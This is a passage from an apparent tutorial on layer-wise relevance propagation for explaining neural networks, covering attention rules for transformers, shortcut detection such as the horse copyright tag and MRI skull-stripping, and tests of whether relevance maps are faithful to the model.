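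This is the basic rule with p in place of w. For normalisation, CP-LRP treats the standard deviation as a constant, so that only the subtraction of the mean is left. That step is linear, and the basic rule applies to it as well:

R(x_i) = sum over j of [x_i·c_ij / (sum over k of x_k·c_kj)] × R(y_j)

Here c_ij is 1 − 1/N if i = j and −1/N otherwise, where N is the number of values in the mean.

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so the queries and keys receive no relevance. It can therefore show that a word's value vector contributed to an output, but not why the model gave that word a particular attention weight.

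AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, also assigns relevance to the attention weights. It divides the relevance of every product equally between the two factors, so the hypothetical neuron above would give 3 to income and 3 to debt. For attention, the weight A_ji receives:

R(A_ji) = sum over p of [A_ji·V_ip / (2·O_jp + ε)] × R(O_jp)

The index p runs over the numbers in each list. The 2 in the denominator halves the share, and the other half goes to the values by the same formula, summed over j instead of p. AttnLRP then sends the relevance of the attention weights s_i back through softmax to the match scores x_i:

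R(x_i) = x_i × (R(s_i) − s_i × sum over j of R(s_j))

For the division in normalisation, each number simply keeps its relevance.

For example, suppose the lender uses a tiny text model that reads two words in an applicant's letter, "permanent" with a value of 4 and "overdue" with a value of −4. Their match scores are 1.10 and 0, respectively, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2.

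| Relevance assigned to | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of "permanent" | 3 | 1.5 |
| Value of "overdue" | −1 | −0.5 |
| Match score of "permanent" | 0 | 0.82 |
| Match score of "overdue" | 0 | 0 |
| Absorbed by softmax | 0 | 0.18 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 |

AttnLRP then divides the 0.82 equally between the query and the key, because their match score is also a product.

The softmax rule, like the basic rule, gives results that depend on where zero lies on the input scale. Adding 1 to both match scores doesn't change the attention weights or the output, but it changes the relevance of the two scores from 0.82 and 0 to 1.57 and −0.75.

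Achtibat and colleagues let softmax absorb some relevance because earlier methods, which forced it to conserve all relevance, could produce extremely large values. Those methods can assign relevance to match scores of exactly 0, and the next backward step then divides by a number close to 0. In one example with the language model LLaMA 2, their relevance values reached the order of 10^15, compared with at most about 4 under AttnLRP or CP-LRP.

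The same two rules cover other parts of newer language models, such as feed-forward layers that multiply two signals and "mixture of experts" layers that use softmax to choose which parts of the network to run. AttnLRP is the better choice for a developer who wants to know why a model focused on a word, because CP-LRP assigns no relevance to the queries and keys. The choice is less clear if the developer only needs a relevance map of the input, because which method does better in tests depends on the model family.

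Transformers can still need composites. Achtibat and colleagues found little visible noise in language models and used the epsilon rule in all linear layers. They did find noise in vision transformers. After searching over rules, they chose the gamma rule outside attention, with γ = 0.25 in convolutional layers and 0.05 in other linear layers, and the epsilon rule for the linear layers inside attention. This setting was best for all three vision transformers they tried, but they caution that other models may need different values.

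### The relevance of word order

Attention on its own ignores word order. To tell "income exceeds debt" from "debt exceeds income", a transformer needs a positional encoding, which represents each token's position. Some models add a list of position numbers to each token's numbers at the input. Many recent ones, including LLaMA, instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position.

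In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) pointed out that earlier LRP methods for transformers did not pass relevance to positional encodings. If position numbers P are added to token numbers E at the input, part of the relevance belongs to P, so a map that shows only E's share does not add up to the score.

They therefore treat every input as a pair of a token and its position. For encodings at the input, the epsilon rule divides the relevance R(z) of the sum:

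R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) × R(z)

They apply AttnLRP's equal split to rotations, so half the relevance of each rotated query and key goes to the rotation. They record this positional relevance separately for each layer. A token's final score is the sum of the positive parts of its token relevance and of its positional relevance in all layers. Because this sum drops the negative parts, the published maps do not add up to the model's score, even though the rules for rotations conserve relevance.

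To compare their method with AttnLRP, Bakish and colleagues rebuilt texts from their most relevant tokens first and measured how far the model's output was from the original. On film reviews, their method reduced this error from AttnLRP's 7.63 to 6.52 for LLaMA 2, or by 14.5%, and by 39% for the much smaller Tiny-LLaMA. (The paper's text gives 51% for Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure matches a variant that uses positional relevance alone.) The reductions for LLaMA 3 were smaller, at 7.7% on multiple-choice questions and 3% on next-word prediction in Wikipedia articles.

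The new method did not improve every result. When the team instead removed the least relevant tokens first, the error for Tiny-LLaMA rose slightly, from 4.03 to 4.08. On image classifiers, the new method did worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons that removed the most relevant regions first.

Positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP, and better on LLaMA 3's multiple-choice questions. Bakish and colleagues interpret this as evidence that position carries much of the signal. In models that encode position with rotations, however, the amount of relevance assigned to position is partly a convention, because the equal split gives a rotation half the relevance of the query or key it acts on, whether or not word order affected the answer. The experiments support including positional relevance in a token's score, but they are weaker evidence that the model relied on position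 to that extent.

### Running LRP as a modified gradient calculation

The obvious way to program LRP is to replace each layer's backward calculation with a propagation rule. Zennit, a widely used toolbox, does this by attaching rules to the building blocks of a network, and Achtibat and colleagues took a similar approach for transformers in their software, LXT.

A simpler method uses the match between the basic rule and gradient times input. Neural network libraries already calculate gradients, and they let a developer mark any number as a constant, so that no gradient flows through it. Ali and colleagues realised that these features are enough to implement CP-LRP. A developer marks the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants, runs the ordinary gradient calculation and multiplies the result by the input.

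Arras and colleagues extended this trick to AttnLRP. To split a product equally, the developer replaces a·b with half of a·b plus a constant copy of the other half. For income times debt, the output is still 3 + 3 = 6, but the gradients are half as large, so gradient times input gives 3 to each factor. The softmax rule needs no change because it already equals gradient times input for that step. Their version ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT's original code on BERT, an older language model, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a small Llama 3 model. It also avoids the divisions that made ε necessary. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to find which past values a forecasting model relies on.

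A bank also has to consider the licence. According to the documentation for LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*), LRP is patented and free of charge only for personal and scientific use.

### DynamicLRP and the computation graph

Toolboxes that attach rules to building blocks need new code whenever someone designs a new block. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, note that LXT needs a customised copy of each model it supports, and that it supports only a handful of families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and BERT. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, works on the computation graph, the record of elementary operations that a library keeps to calculate gradients. New architectures mostly combine the same additions, multiplications and reshaping steps in new ways. With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15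 models for images, text and audio, without model-specific code.

The main difficulty is that the graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of a + b does not depend on a or b, so the library keeps neither, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. When DynamicLRP reaches such an operation, it creates a placeholder called a promise and continues backwards until it finds stored values from which it can recalculate a and b. It then divides the relevance between them.

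On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP on a faithfulness test and processed 9.7 images per second to AttnLRP's 6.0, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory to AttnLRP's 0.96. On VGG-16, it scored slightly higher than Zennit (1.77 against 1.69) but was about a quarter slower. Lee and Millan Arias present it as practical for models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the largest language models.

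Even if every operation has a rule, some of the rules may be poor. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance between the two numbers in proportion to their absolute size. If an addition combined 2 and −3, like the output of the loan network, its relevance of −1 would be split into −0.4 and −0.6. The 2 would receive negative relevance even though it raised the score, as in the example from Bach and colleagues that also splits relevance by absolute size. The developer also has to choose settings. For the vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias set γ to 130 in the convolutional layer and 0.001 in the linear layers, and skipped softmax.

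### What it costs, and who can run it

LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, but the backward pass uses the output of every layer, and storing all these outputs takes a lot of memory. Checkpointing stores only some of them and recalculates the rest, which adds a second forward pass. Memory use then grows with the square root of the number of layers. Methods that remove one token at a time need very little memory, but they need a forward pass for each token, so a text of 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 passes.

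For the largest models, memory can be the tighter limit. On a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, Achtibat and colleagues could test the effect of removing tokens from a 4,096-token text with the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, but LRP ran out of memory even with checkpointing. When LRP fits in memory, it takes little enough computation to run while the model is answering. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules in this way to reduce false statements by models that process both images and text.

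A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has the weights and internal outputs that LRP needs. A lender that uses a closed model through a vendor's interface receives only the model's answers, sometimes with probabilities, and cannot run LRP. The vendor could calculate the relevance scores and pass them on, but the lender could not check them. Running LRP on a similar open model would not help the applicant, because it would explain the output of a model that did not make the decision.

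## Using relevance maps to find out what a model relies on

A relevance map describes one decision, but developers and auditors usually want to know about the model as a whole, such as whether it often relies on a feature unrelated to its task. To find out, an analyst looks for a pattern across many maps, forms a hypothesis about what the model uses, and tests it by changing the input or the model. The test is necessary because the hypothesis rests on the analyst's interpretation of the maps.

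### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The best-known finding of this kind comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that turns small patches of an image into statistics and feeds them to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, and their scores didn't reveal that anything was wrong. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

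The network's relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider, whereas the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The tagged photographs came from one horse-themed picture archive, and researchers had used the full dataset as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues call a model's reliance on such a cue a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions.

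They then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, and the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model labelled it "horse". Since only the tag had changed, it determined that model's output for these pictures. This was consistent with results across the test set, where the Fisher vector model recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, and the network did not.

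Other findings in the paper have weaker support. In the Fisher vector model's maps for boats, the water had positive relevance and the boats often had negative relevance. The model classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane". This is consistent with the model detecting water, but the picture also differs from ordinary boat pictures in other ways, so this is a less controlled test than removing a tag.

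### Sorting many maps into groups

The researchers first noticed the tag by looking at individual maps, which takes too long for a large dataset. They therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups maps by similarity. It computes a map for every picture in a category, shrinks each map to 20 by 20 values and links it to the maps most similar to it. The remaining task is to count the groups in this network of links. In its simplest form, the calculation uses the matrix

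L = D − W

where W has a 1 for every linked pair and D lists how many links each map has. The number of eigenvalues of L (numbers that characterise a matrix) that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually overlap a little, so an analyst looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

Four applicants scored by the loan network from the first section illustrate why it helps to group relevance maps instead of inputs. The relevance scores below use the basic rule.

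| Applicant | Income, debt, years in job | Relevance of each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1 | 12, −14, 1 |
| B | 3.2, 2, 1 | 12.8, −14, 1 |
| C | 3, 1, 1 | 3, −1, 1 |
| D | 4, 1, 2 | 4, −1, 2 |

Linking each applicant to the one with the most similar relevance scores pairs A with B and C with D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Two of them are zero, so there are two groups, one in which the neuron h2 is active and one in which it is not. Linking applicants by their features instead joins all four in a chain, because C's features are closest to A's. Only one eigenvalue is then zero, so the grouping does not show that the network treats applicants in two different ways.

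The horse photographs gave a similar contrast. The photographs themselves formed a single group, and so did the neural network's maps. But the Fisher vector model's maps formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted the hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, and the other two highlighted the tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape photographs.

SpRAy also revealed something about the neural network that people had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 categories. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the pictures by repeating their border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually added strips of plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the effect of the padding by changing it. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score more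 than any other padding they tried, and sky-blue strips raised it in pictures that contained no aeroplane. The strips therefore influenced the score, although the network did not mainly depend on them to recognise aeroplanes.

An analyst still has to look at each group and decide whether its feature is legitimate. The method can also miss a shortcut that affects every picture in a category in the same way, because the maps would then form only one group.

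### Questions that a relevance map leaves open

Applicants A and C have the same income and have spent the same time in their jobs, but the relevance of income is 12 for A and 3 for C because A's higher debt activates h2. A's map gives separate relevance scores for income and debt, but it does not show that the score for income depends on the debt. An analyst has to compare maps or vary the debt to find out how the features combine.

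A relevance map also doesn't show causes outside the model. A's year in the job has a relevance of 1, which means that it raised the score. But staying in a job longer may not make people more likely to repay a loan, because the network may have only picked up a correlation in past cases.

A map also cannot show whether a decision was right. The Fisher vector model correctly identified horses in the tagged photographs, even though the tag it relied on would be useless in any other collection. A refused applicant's relevance scores add up to the model's score whether or not that person would have repaid the loan.

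A relevance map of an image shows where the relevant pixels are, but not what the model detected there. If the map highlights the eyes in a portrait, the model may have responded to their colour, their shape or the wrinkles around them.

### Tracing relevance through chosen neurons

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) addresses this last problem. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it with a network that estimates age from portraits. Ordinary maps highlighted the eye region in all three of the paper's examples. CRP showed that large irises had counted towards the youngest age group and heavy wrinkles towards the oldest.

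CRP runs LRP's backward pass as usual down to a chosen layer, then propagates relevance only from selected neurons in that layer.

For the refused applicant (A in the table), income has a relevance of 12. Keeping only the relevance that passes through neuron h2 leaves 9, or three quarters of the total.

The formulas in the loan network show what each neuron does, but in an image network an analyst has to work this out from examples. Image networks contain channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in the picture. The usual approach is to collect the pictures that activate a channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the pictures in which the channel was most relevant to the output, because a channel can be active without contributing to the decision. In one network, four channels responded to buttons in pictures of both laptops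 and remote controls. Two of them, for round buttons, counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did the opposite.

CRP can also trace a channel's relevance to channels in the layer below. For a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, a channel for animals on branches got part of its relevance from channels for wood and for bright feathers. The researchers chose these labels by interpreting example pictures, so someone else might label the channels differently.

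To test whether CRP helps people, Achtibat and colleagues recruited 25 online participants for each of five explanation methods. They trained two image classifiers, one that had learned to use a black border around the picture and one that had not, and asked participants to judge from the explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP, participants were right in 89.1% of the cases where the border had an effect and 72.6% of the cases where it had none. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, came second with 74.9% and 52.6%. Integrated gradients, another attribution method, came last with 53.7% and 49.7%, about as good as guessing, yet the people who used it were the most confident. Participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods. They knew in advance which flaw to look for, so the study does not show that CRP helps people discover an unexpected one.

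Another experiment shows why a suspicious map needs testing. In a photograph of a safe, much of the relevance lay on a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues switched off up to 20 of the channels most relevant to the watermark and found that it had helped the network but was not decisive. One of these channels also responded to watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops and other objects. But it also detected legitimate features, such as a puma's whiskers or a spider's web, so deleting it to remove the shortcut could damage other predictions.

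A concept can also be spread across several neurons, and a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) therefore represent a suspected shortcut as a weighted combination of neurons, which they calculate from pictures with and without the shortcut. They rank the remaining pictures by how strongly they activate this combination, then run LRP backwards from it to locate the shortcut in each picture. For instance, they used this method to locate plasters in photographs of skin. Plasters appear mostly next to harmless lesions, so a model can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless, and may then miss a melanoma.

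### Brain scans and the outline of the brain

In medicine, it can be hard to tell whether a model relies on a sign of disease or on a shortcut. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, trained networks to distinguish 990 brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 990 scans of healthy people of similar age and sex. Many researchers first use software to remove the skull from such scans. The networks' accuracy averaged 71.1% without this step and 81.6% with it. Most of the relevance in the maps lay at the boundary of the brain tissue, where removing the skull had created a sharp edge, which may explain the higher accuracy.

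Tinauer and colleagues tested this by converting the scans without skulls to pure black and white and training new networks on them. The conversion removed the texture of the tissue but kept its shape. Accuracy was between 78.1% and 81.6%, depending on the brightness cutoff between black and white. The researchers conclude that removing the skull leads networks to use the outline of the brain as a shortcut.

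The experiment shows that shape is enough for roughly the same accuracy. The original networks may still have used texture, because a network trained without it may learn a different strategy. Scans that still included the skull also reached 78.0% after conversion at the highest brightness threshold, so removing the skull was not the only way to get most of the improvement. Doctors already use brain shrinkage as a marker of Alzheimer's disease, so an outline can contain real medical information. Relevance at the edge of the brain could reflect the disease, the software that removed the skull, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the maps alone.

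### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a model that someone else has trained without labels on a very large collection of images, a form of unsupervised learning. They then train a small classifier on its representations, the lists of numbers it produces for each image. A shortcut in the original model can therefore affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts with BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. If Φ_k is the k-th number in the representation, then:

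BiLRP = sum over k of LRP(Φ_k(first image)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(second image))

The symbol ⊗ means that every relevance score of the first image is multiplied by every score of the second. The products show which pairs of regions make the two images similar, a kind of combination that an ordinary map leaves out.

One of the models Kauffmann and colleagues studied was PubMedCLIP, which learned from medical images and their captions. A classifier built on it detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It made no mistakes on test images from an older hospital collection, but on the more varied images from the second source, it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 healthy cases (40%). BiLRP maps of pairs of COVID-19 scans showed that their similarity came from writing on the images. The researchers attribute the false alarms to this. Their explanation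 is plausible, but they inferred it from the maps and the pattern of errors rather than testing it by removing the writing from the scans.

According to the relevance maps, CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions, relied on a logo in pictures of garbage trucks, while SimCLR, which learns by comparing altered versions of the same picture, relied on the truck. To test this, the researchers added a logo to every truck picture, so that it no longer helped to tell types of truck apart. The maps also showed that D2Neighbors, a simple model that flags faulty products by comparing their pixels with those of sound ones, depended on very fine detail, including in the background. The researchers therefore switched to a method of shrinking images that smooths out such detail.

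| Model and change | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, logo on every truck (accuracy) | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, logo on every truck (accuracy) | 74.8% | 74.5% | not needed |
| D2Neighbors, smoother images (F1 score) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The F1 score combines the share of faults a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. After the change, D2Neighbors missed 26% of faulty products instead of 4%, even though the image quality improved. The researchers based their repairs on the maps. They removed the channels in CLIP that responded most to text, and they blurred the input images for D2Neighbors. The results for CLIP and SimCLR are especially convincing because the maps had indicated which of the two models the logo would affect.

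*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported such effects in models that flag unusual inputs, and every model in that study showed them in at least some cases. It predates the work of Kauffmann and colleagues, who present theirs as the first to show such effects in unsupervised learning.

### Neurons and false statements in language models

Researchers have used LRP to look for neurons in language models that serve a particular purpose. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) searched the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 for neurons that it needs for one language in particular. They used LRP's rules for attention to calculate each neuron's relevance for many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. For each language, they selected neurons whose relevance was concentrated in a few very high or low values for that language but not for the others. Then they switched these neurons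 off and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language, with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Selected for Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, same number | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Selected for Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, same number | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

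Switching off the neurons selected for Vietnamese reduced the model's Vietnamese performance to the level of guessing, while switching off random neurons had far less effect. Removing neurons chosen by an older method, which selects them by how often they are active, did not lower Vietnamese performance at all. But switching off the neurons that Le and Li selected also lowered English performance by more than 10 percentage points, so these neurons are not specific to Vietnamese. The method failed for Chinese, where the selected neurons mattered less than random ones. This contradicts Le and Li's claim that their method consistently does better than random selection.

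LRP can also help change a model's behaviour. Models that answer questions about pictures sometimes describe objects that are not there. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* reports that this often happens when the picture has little relevance compared with the text. For each word of the answer, its method calculates the relevance of the picture and the text, then slightly adjusts the keys and values in the model's attention layers to give the picture more relevance. A penalty discourages adjustments that move too far from the model's original predictions. The method discards the adjustment before the next word, so the model's weights never change.

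With this method, LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, correctly answered 87.9% of yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, up from 79.8%. When it described pictures, the share of sentences that mentioned an invented object fell from 52% to 42.7%. It also mentioned fewer of the objects in the pictures (72% instead of 75.2%), so part of this improvement may come from more cautious descriptions. Caution cannot explain the result for a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, which mentioned slightly more of the real objects while its share of sentences with invented ones fell from 25.6% to 21.2%.

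## Checking that relevance scores are true to the model

A relevance map can look convincing and still be wrong about what the model computed. Nobody can observe a large model's reasoning directly. Researchers therefore assess faithfulness with indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains. Checking the software takes the least effort, so it makes sense to do that first.

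### Adding up the relevance

The conservation check compares the sum of the features' relevances with the score. Arras and colleagues point out that the two match exactly only if all biases are zero, so a developer sets the biases to zero before running the check. The version of the loan network that records income as the difference from 30,000 euros has biases of 3 and −3. Its relevances of 0, −14 and 1 add up to −13, but the score is −1. With the biases set to zero, the score for the same inputs is −12 and the basic rule assigns all −12 to debt, so the code passes the check.

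A mismatch in the bias-free copy means either that the code has a bug or that a rule absorbs relevance by design, as the epsilon rule and AttnLRP's softmax rule do. A match shows very little about the model, since giving each loan feature −1/3 would also produce a match.

### Removing one feature at a time

The next step is to remove a feature, run the model again and see how much the score changes. For the refused applicant, removing a feature can mean setting it to zero.

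| Feature set to zero | New score | Old score minus new score | LRP, basic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −12 | 11 | 12 |
| Debt | 4 | −5 | −14 |
| Years in the job | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The signs agree, but LRP ranks debt as the most important feature and removal ranks income first. The rankings differ because the basic rule uses the slopes at the applicant's actual values, and removal moves far from those values. For debt, the slope of −7 no longer applies below 15,000 euros, where the neuron h2 is off. The discrepancy for income is smaller but has the same cause. The neuron h1 switches off when income drops to 10,000 euros, so the last 10,000 euros lower the score by 3 instead of 4.

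Removal scores also don't split the model's score among the inputs. They add up to 7, while the model's score is −1. Removing income and debt together changes the model's score by −2, not by the sum of their separate removal scores, 11 − 5 = 6.

### Removing features in order of relevance

For images, the usual test removes many regions one after another. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) set out the standard version. It ranks the regions of an image by relevance, overwrites them with random values, starting with the most relevant, and averages the drop in the score over all steps:

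AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × sum over k from 0 to L of (original score − score after k removals)

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and L is the number of regions removed. A larger AOPC means the score fell faster, so the map had highlighted regions that mattered. The experiment used 5,040 pictures from each of three collections and removed 100 small squares from each picture, or 15.7% of its area. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and the epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule. Maps of the gradient's size did worse than a random order on one collection, whose photographs differed from the classifier's training photographs.

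The test needs an adjustment for models with two possible decisions, because evidence for a refusal makes the score more negative. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), which applies LRP to recordings of brain activity, multiplies each relevance by the sign of the score before ranking. For the refused applicant, this ranks debt first, then years, then income. Removing the features in that order changes the score from −1 to 4, then 3, then 0, which are 5, 4 and 1 above the original. The average increase is 2.5, counting the starting point as 0.

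*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing such a score with those of a random order and the best order that a brute-force search can find. Three features have only six possible orders. Their average score is −0.75 and the highest is 2.5, which is the score of LRP's order.

However, all five propagation rules from the earlier comparison produce this order. The test uses only the ranking, so it can't show whether the relevance of income should be 12 or 1.5. A developer can still use it to rule out bad settings in a large network, where the rules produce different rankings. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) chose the LRP rules for each of three models of gene activity by masking genes and keeping the most faithful combination. LRP then scored highest among the methods compared, though tuning it with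 the same test may have given it an advantage.

### Inputs that the model never learned to handle

Removing part of an input can produce one that rarely occurs in practice, such as a loan applicant with no income and 20,000 euros of debt or, rarer still, a photograph with squares of random noise. The model's score may then drop because the input is unusual, whether or not the removed part mattered.

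*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examined this by adding random masks to a comparison of attribution methods on ImageNet. It found that how far the score fell depended on both the information in the removed pixels and how isolated those pixels were from one another. A method that scatters relevance over single pixels can therefore get a different result from one that concentrates it in compact regions, even if both are equally faithful.

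Less disruptive replacements help somewhat. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replaced patches with a blurred copy of the same picture, which preserves the colours and removes the texture. In their tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But they concede that different replacements give different measurements.

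The loan network shows how large that effect can be. Suppose the average applicant earns 40,000 euros, owes 10,000 and has spent two years in the job. Replacing each feature with the average instead of zero changes the removal scores from 11, −5 and 1 to −4, −4 and −1. Income now counts against the applicant because it is below average. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first compares the applicant's features with zero and the second compares them with the average.

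Another approach is to retrain the model on inputs with the supposedly important parts removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. This requires a full training run for each method and tests a new model, which may have learned to use the rest of the input instead. For a lender, it is more practical to replace features with values from real applications and report the values used.

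### Sentences with a known answer

Developers can also test relevance scores without altering inputs. They choose a task for which people already know what the model should rely on, then check whether the relevance falls on those parts of the input.

Arras and colleagues tested relevance scores on subject-verb agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", not "cabinet". They took about 29,000 such cases from real text, explained the difference between a model's scores for the singular and plural verb, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the most relevance. They counted only cases where the model predicted correctly. The methods they compared included CP-LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit also divides up the score but does not trace relevance back through a transformer's feed-forward layers.

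| Subject among the top two tokens | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 64.1% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| CP-LRP | 68.8% | 56.0% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 55.5% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
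| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 21.2% | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Random | 8.0% | 8.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

AttnLRP is far ahead on the Llama models, and ALTI-Logit is ahead on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between model families with such similar components. A developer therefore can't assume that the best method for one model is best for another. Plain gradient times input does no better than chance on GPT-2 small, which shows how much the special rules for attention and normalisation contribute.

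The results also depend on the measure. Arras and colleagues instead counted how often tokens had the "right" sign, meaning positive for the subject and not positive for everything else. Gradient times input scored highest, at 50% to 61%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and every other method scored below chance. The team concluded that the measure was unsuitable because other words can legitimately support the correct verb.

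The known answer can also be wrong. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even when the verb agreed with another subject. With the correct subjects marked, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small, which measures how high the subject ranks, rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. Even a correctly marked subject is only the word that grammar requires, and a model may arrive at the right verb form in some other way. Nobody has such a list of answers for credit decisions, so a lender would have to create a case with a known answer, for instance by adding a feature with weights of zero and checking that its relevance is zero.

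### Randomising the weights

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a faithful explanation should change when random numbers replace them. To test this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a related test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

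The gradient maps changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network, produced maps that hardly changed even when the whole network was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training on the labels.

The study tested LRP only indirectly, through gradient times input, which equals LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks. In one example, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because multiplying by the input copies the picture into the map. But the signs were scrambled almost immediately, and the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero when the comparison included signs. Someone who looks only at which areas light up could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

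### Rules that ignore the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) extended the test to other LRP rules and found a more serious problem. With the positive-only rule, the map barely depends on the layers near the output, which produce the final decision. On VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph were almost identical.

A small example shows the cause. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the one directly below and 40% to the other. Relevance that starts at the left neuron is split 60 to 40 between left and right after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. Relevance that starts at the right neuron is split 49.6 to 50.4 after three layers, which is almost the same. After a few more layers, nobody could tell from the map where the relevance started.

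Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Under the positive-only rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the output layer can change the scale or sign of the map but not its pattern. Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron in the example passed 160% straight down and −60% across, relevance would still be conserved, but the difference between the two starting points would grow with every layer.

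To measure the effect, they started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and compared the resulting relevance using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The positive-only rule and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 reached a similarity of at least 0.99 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The basic rule did not converge. The alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50.

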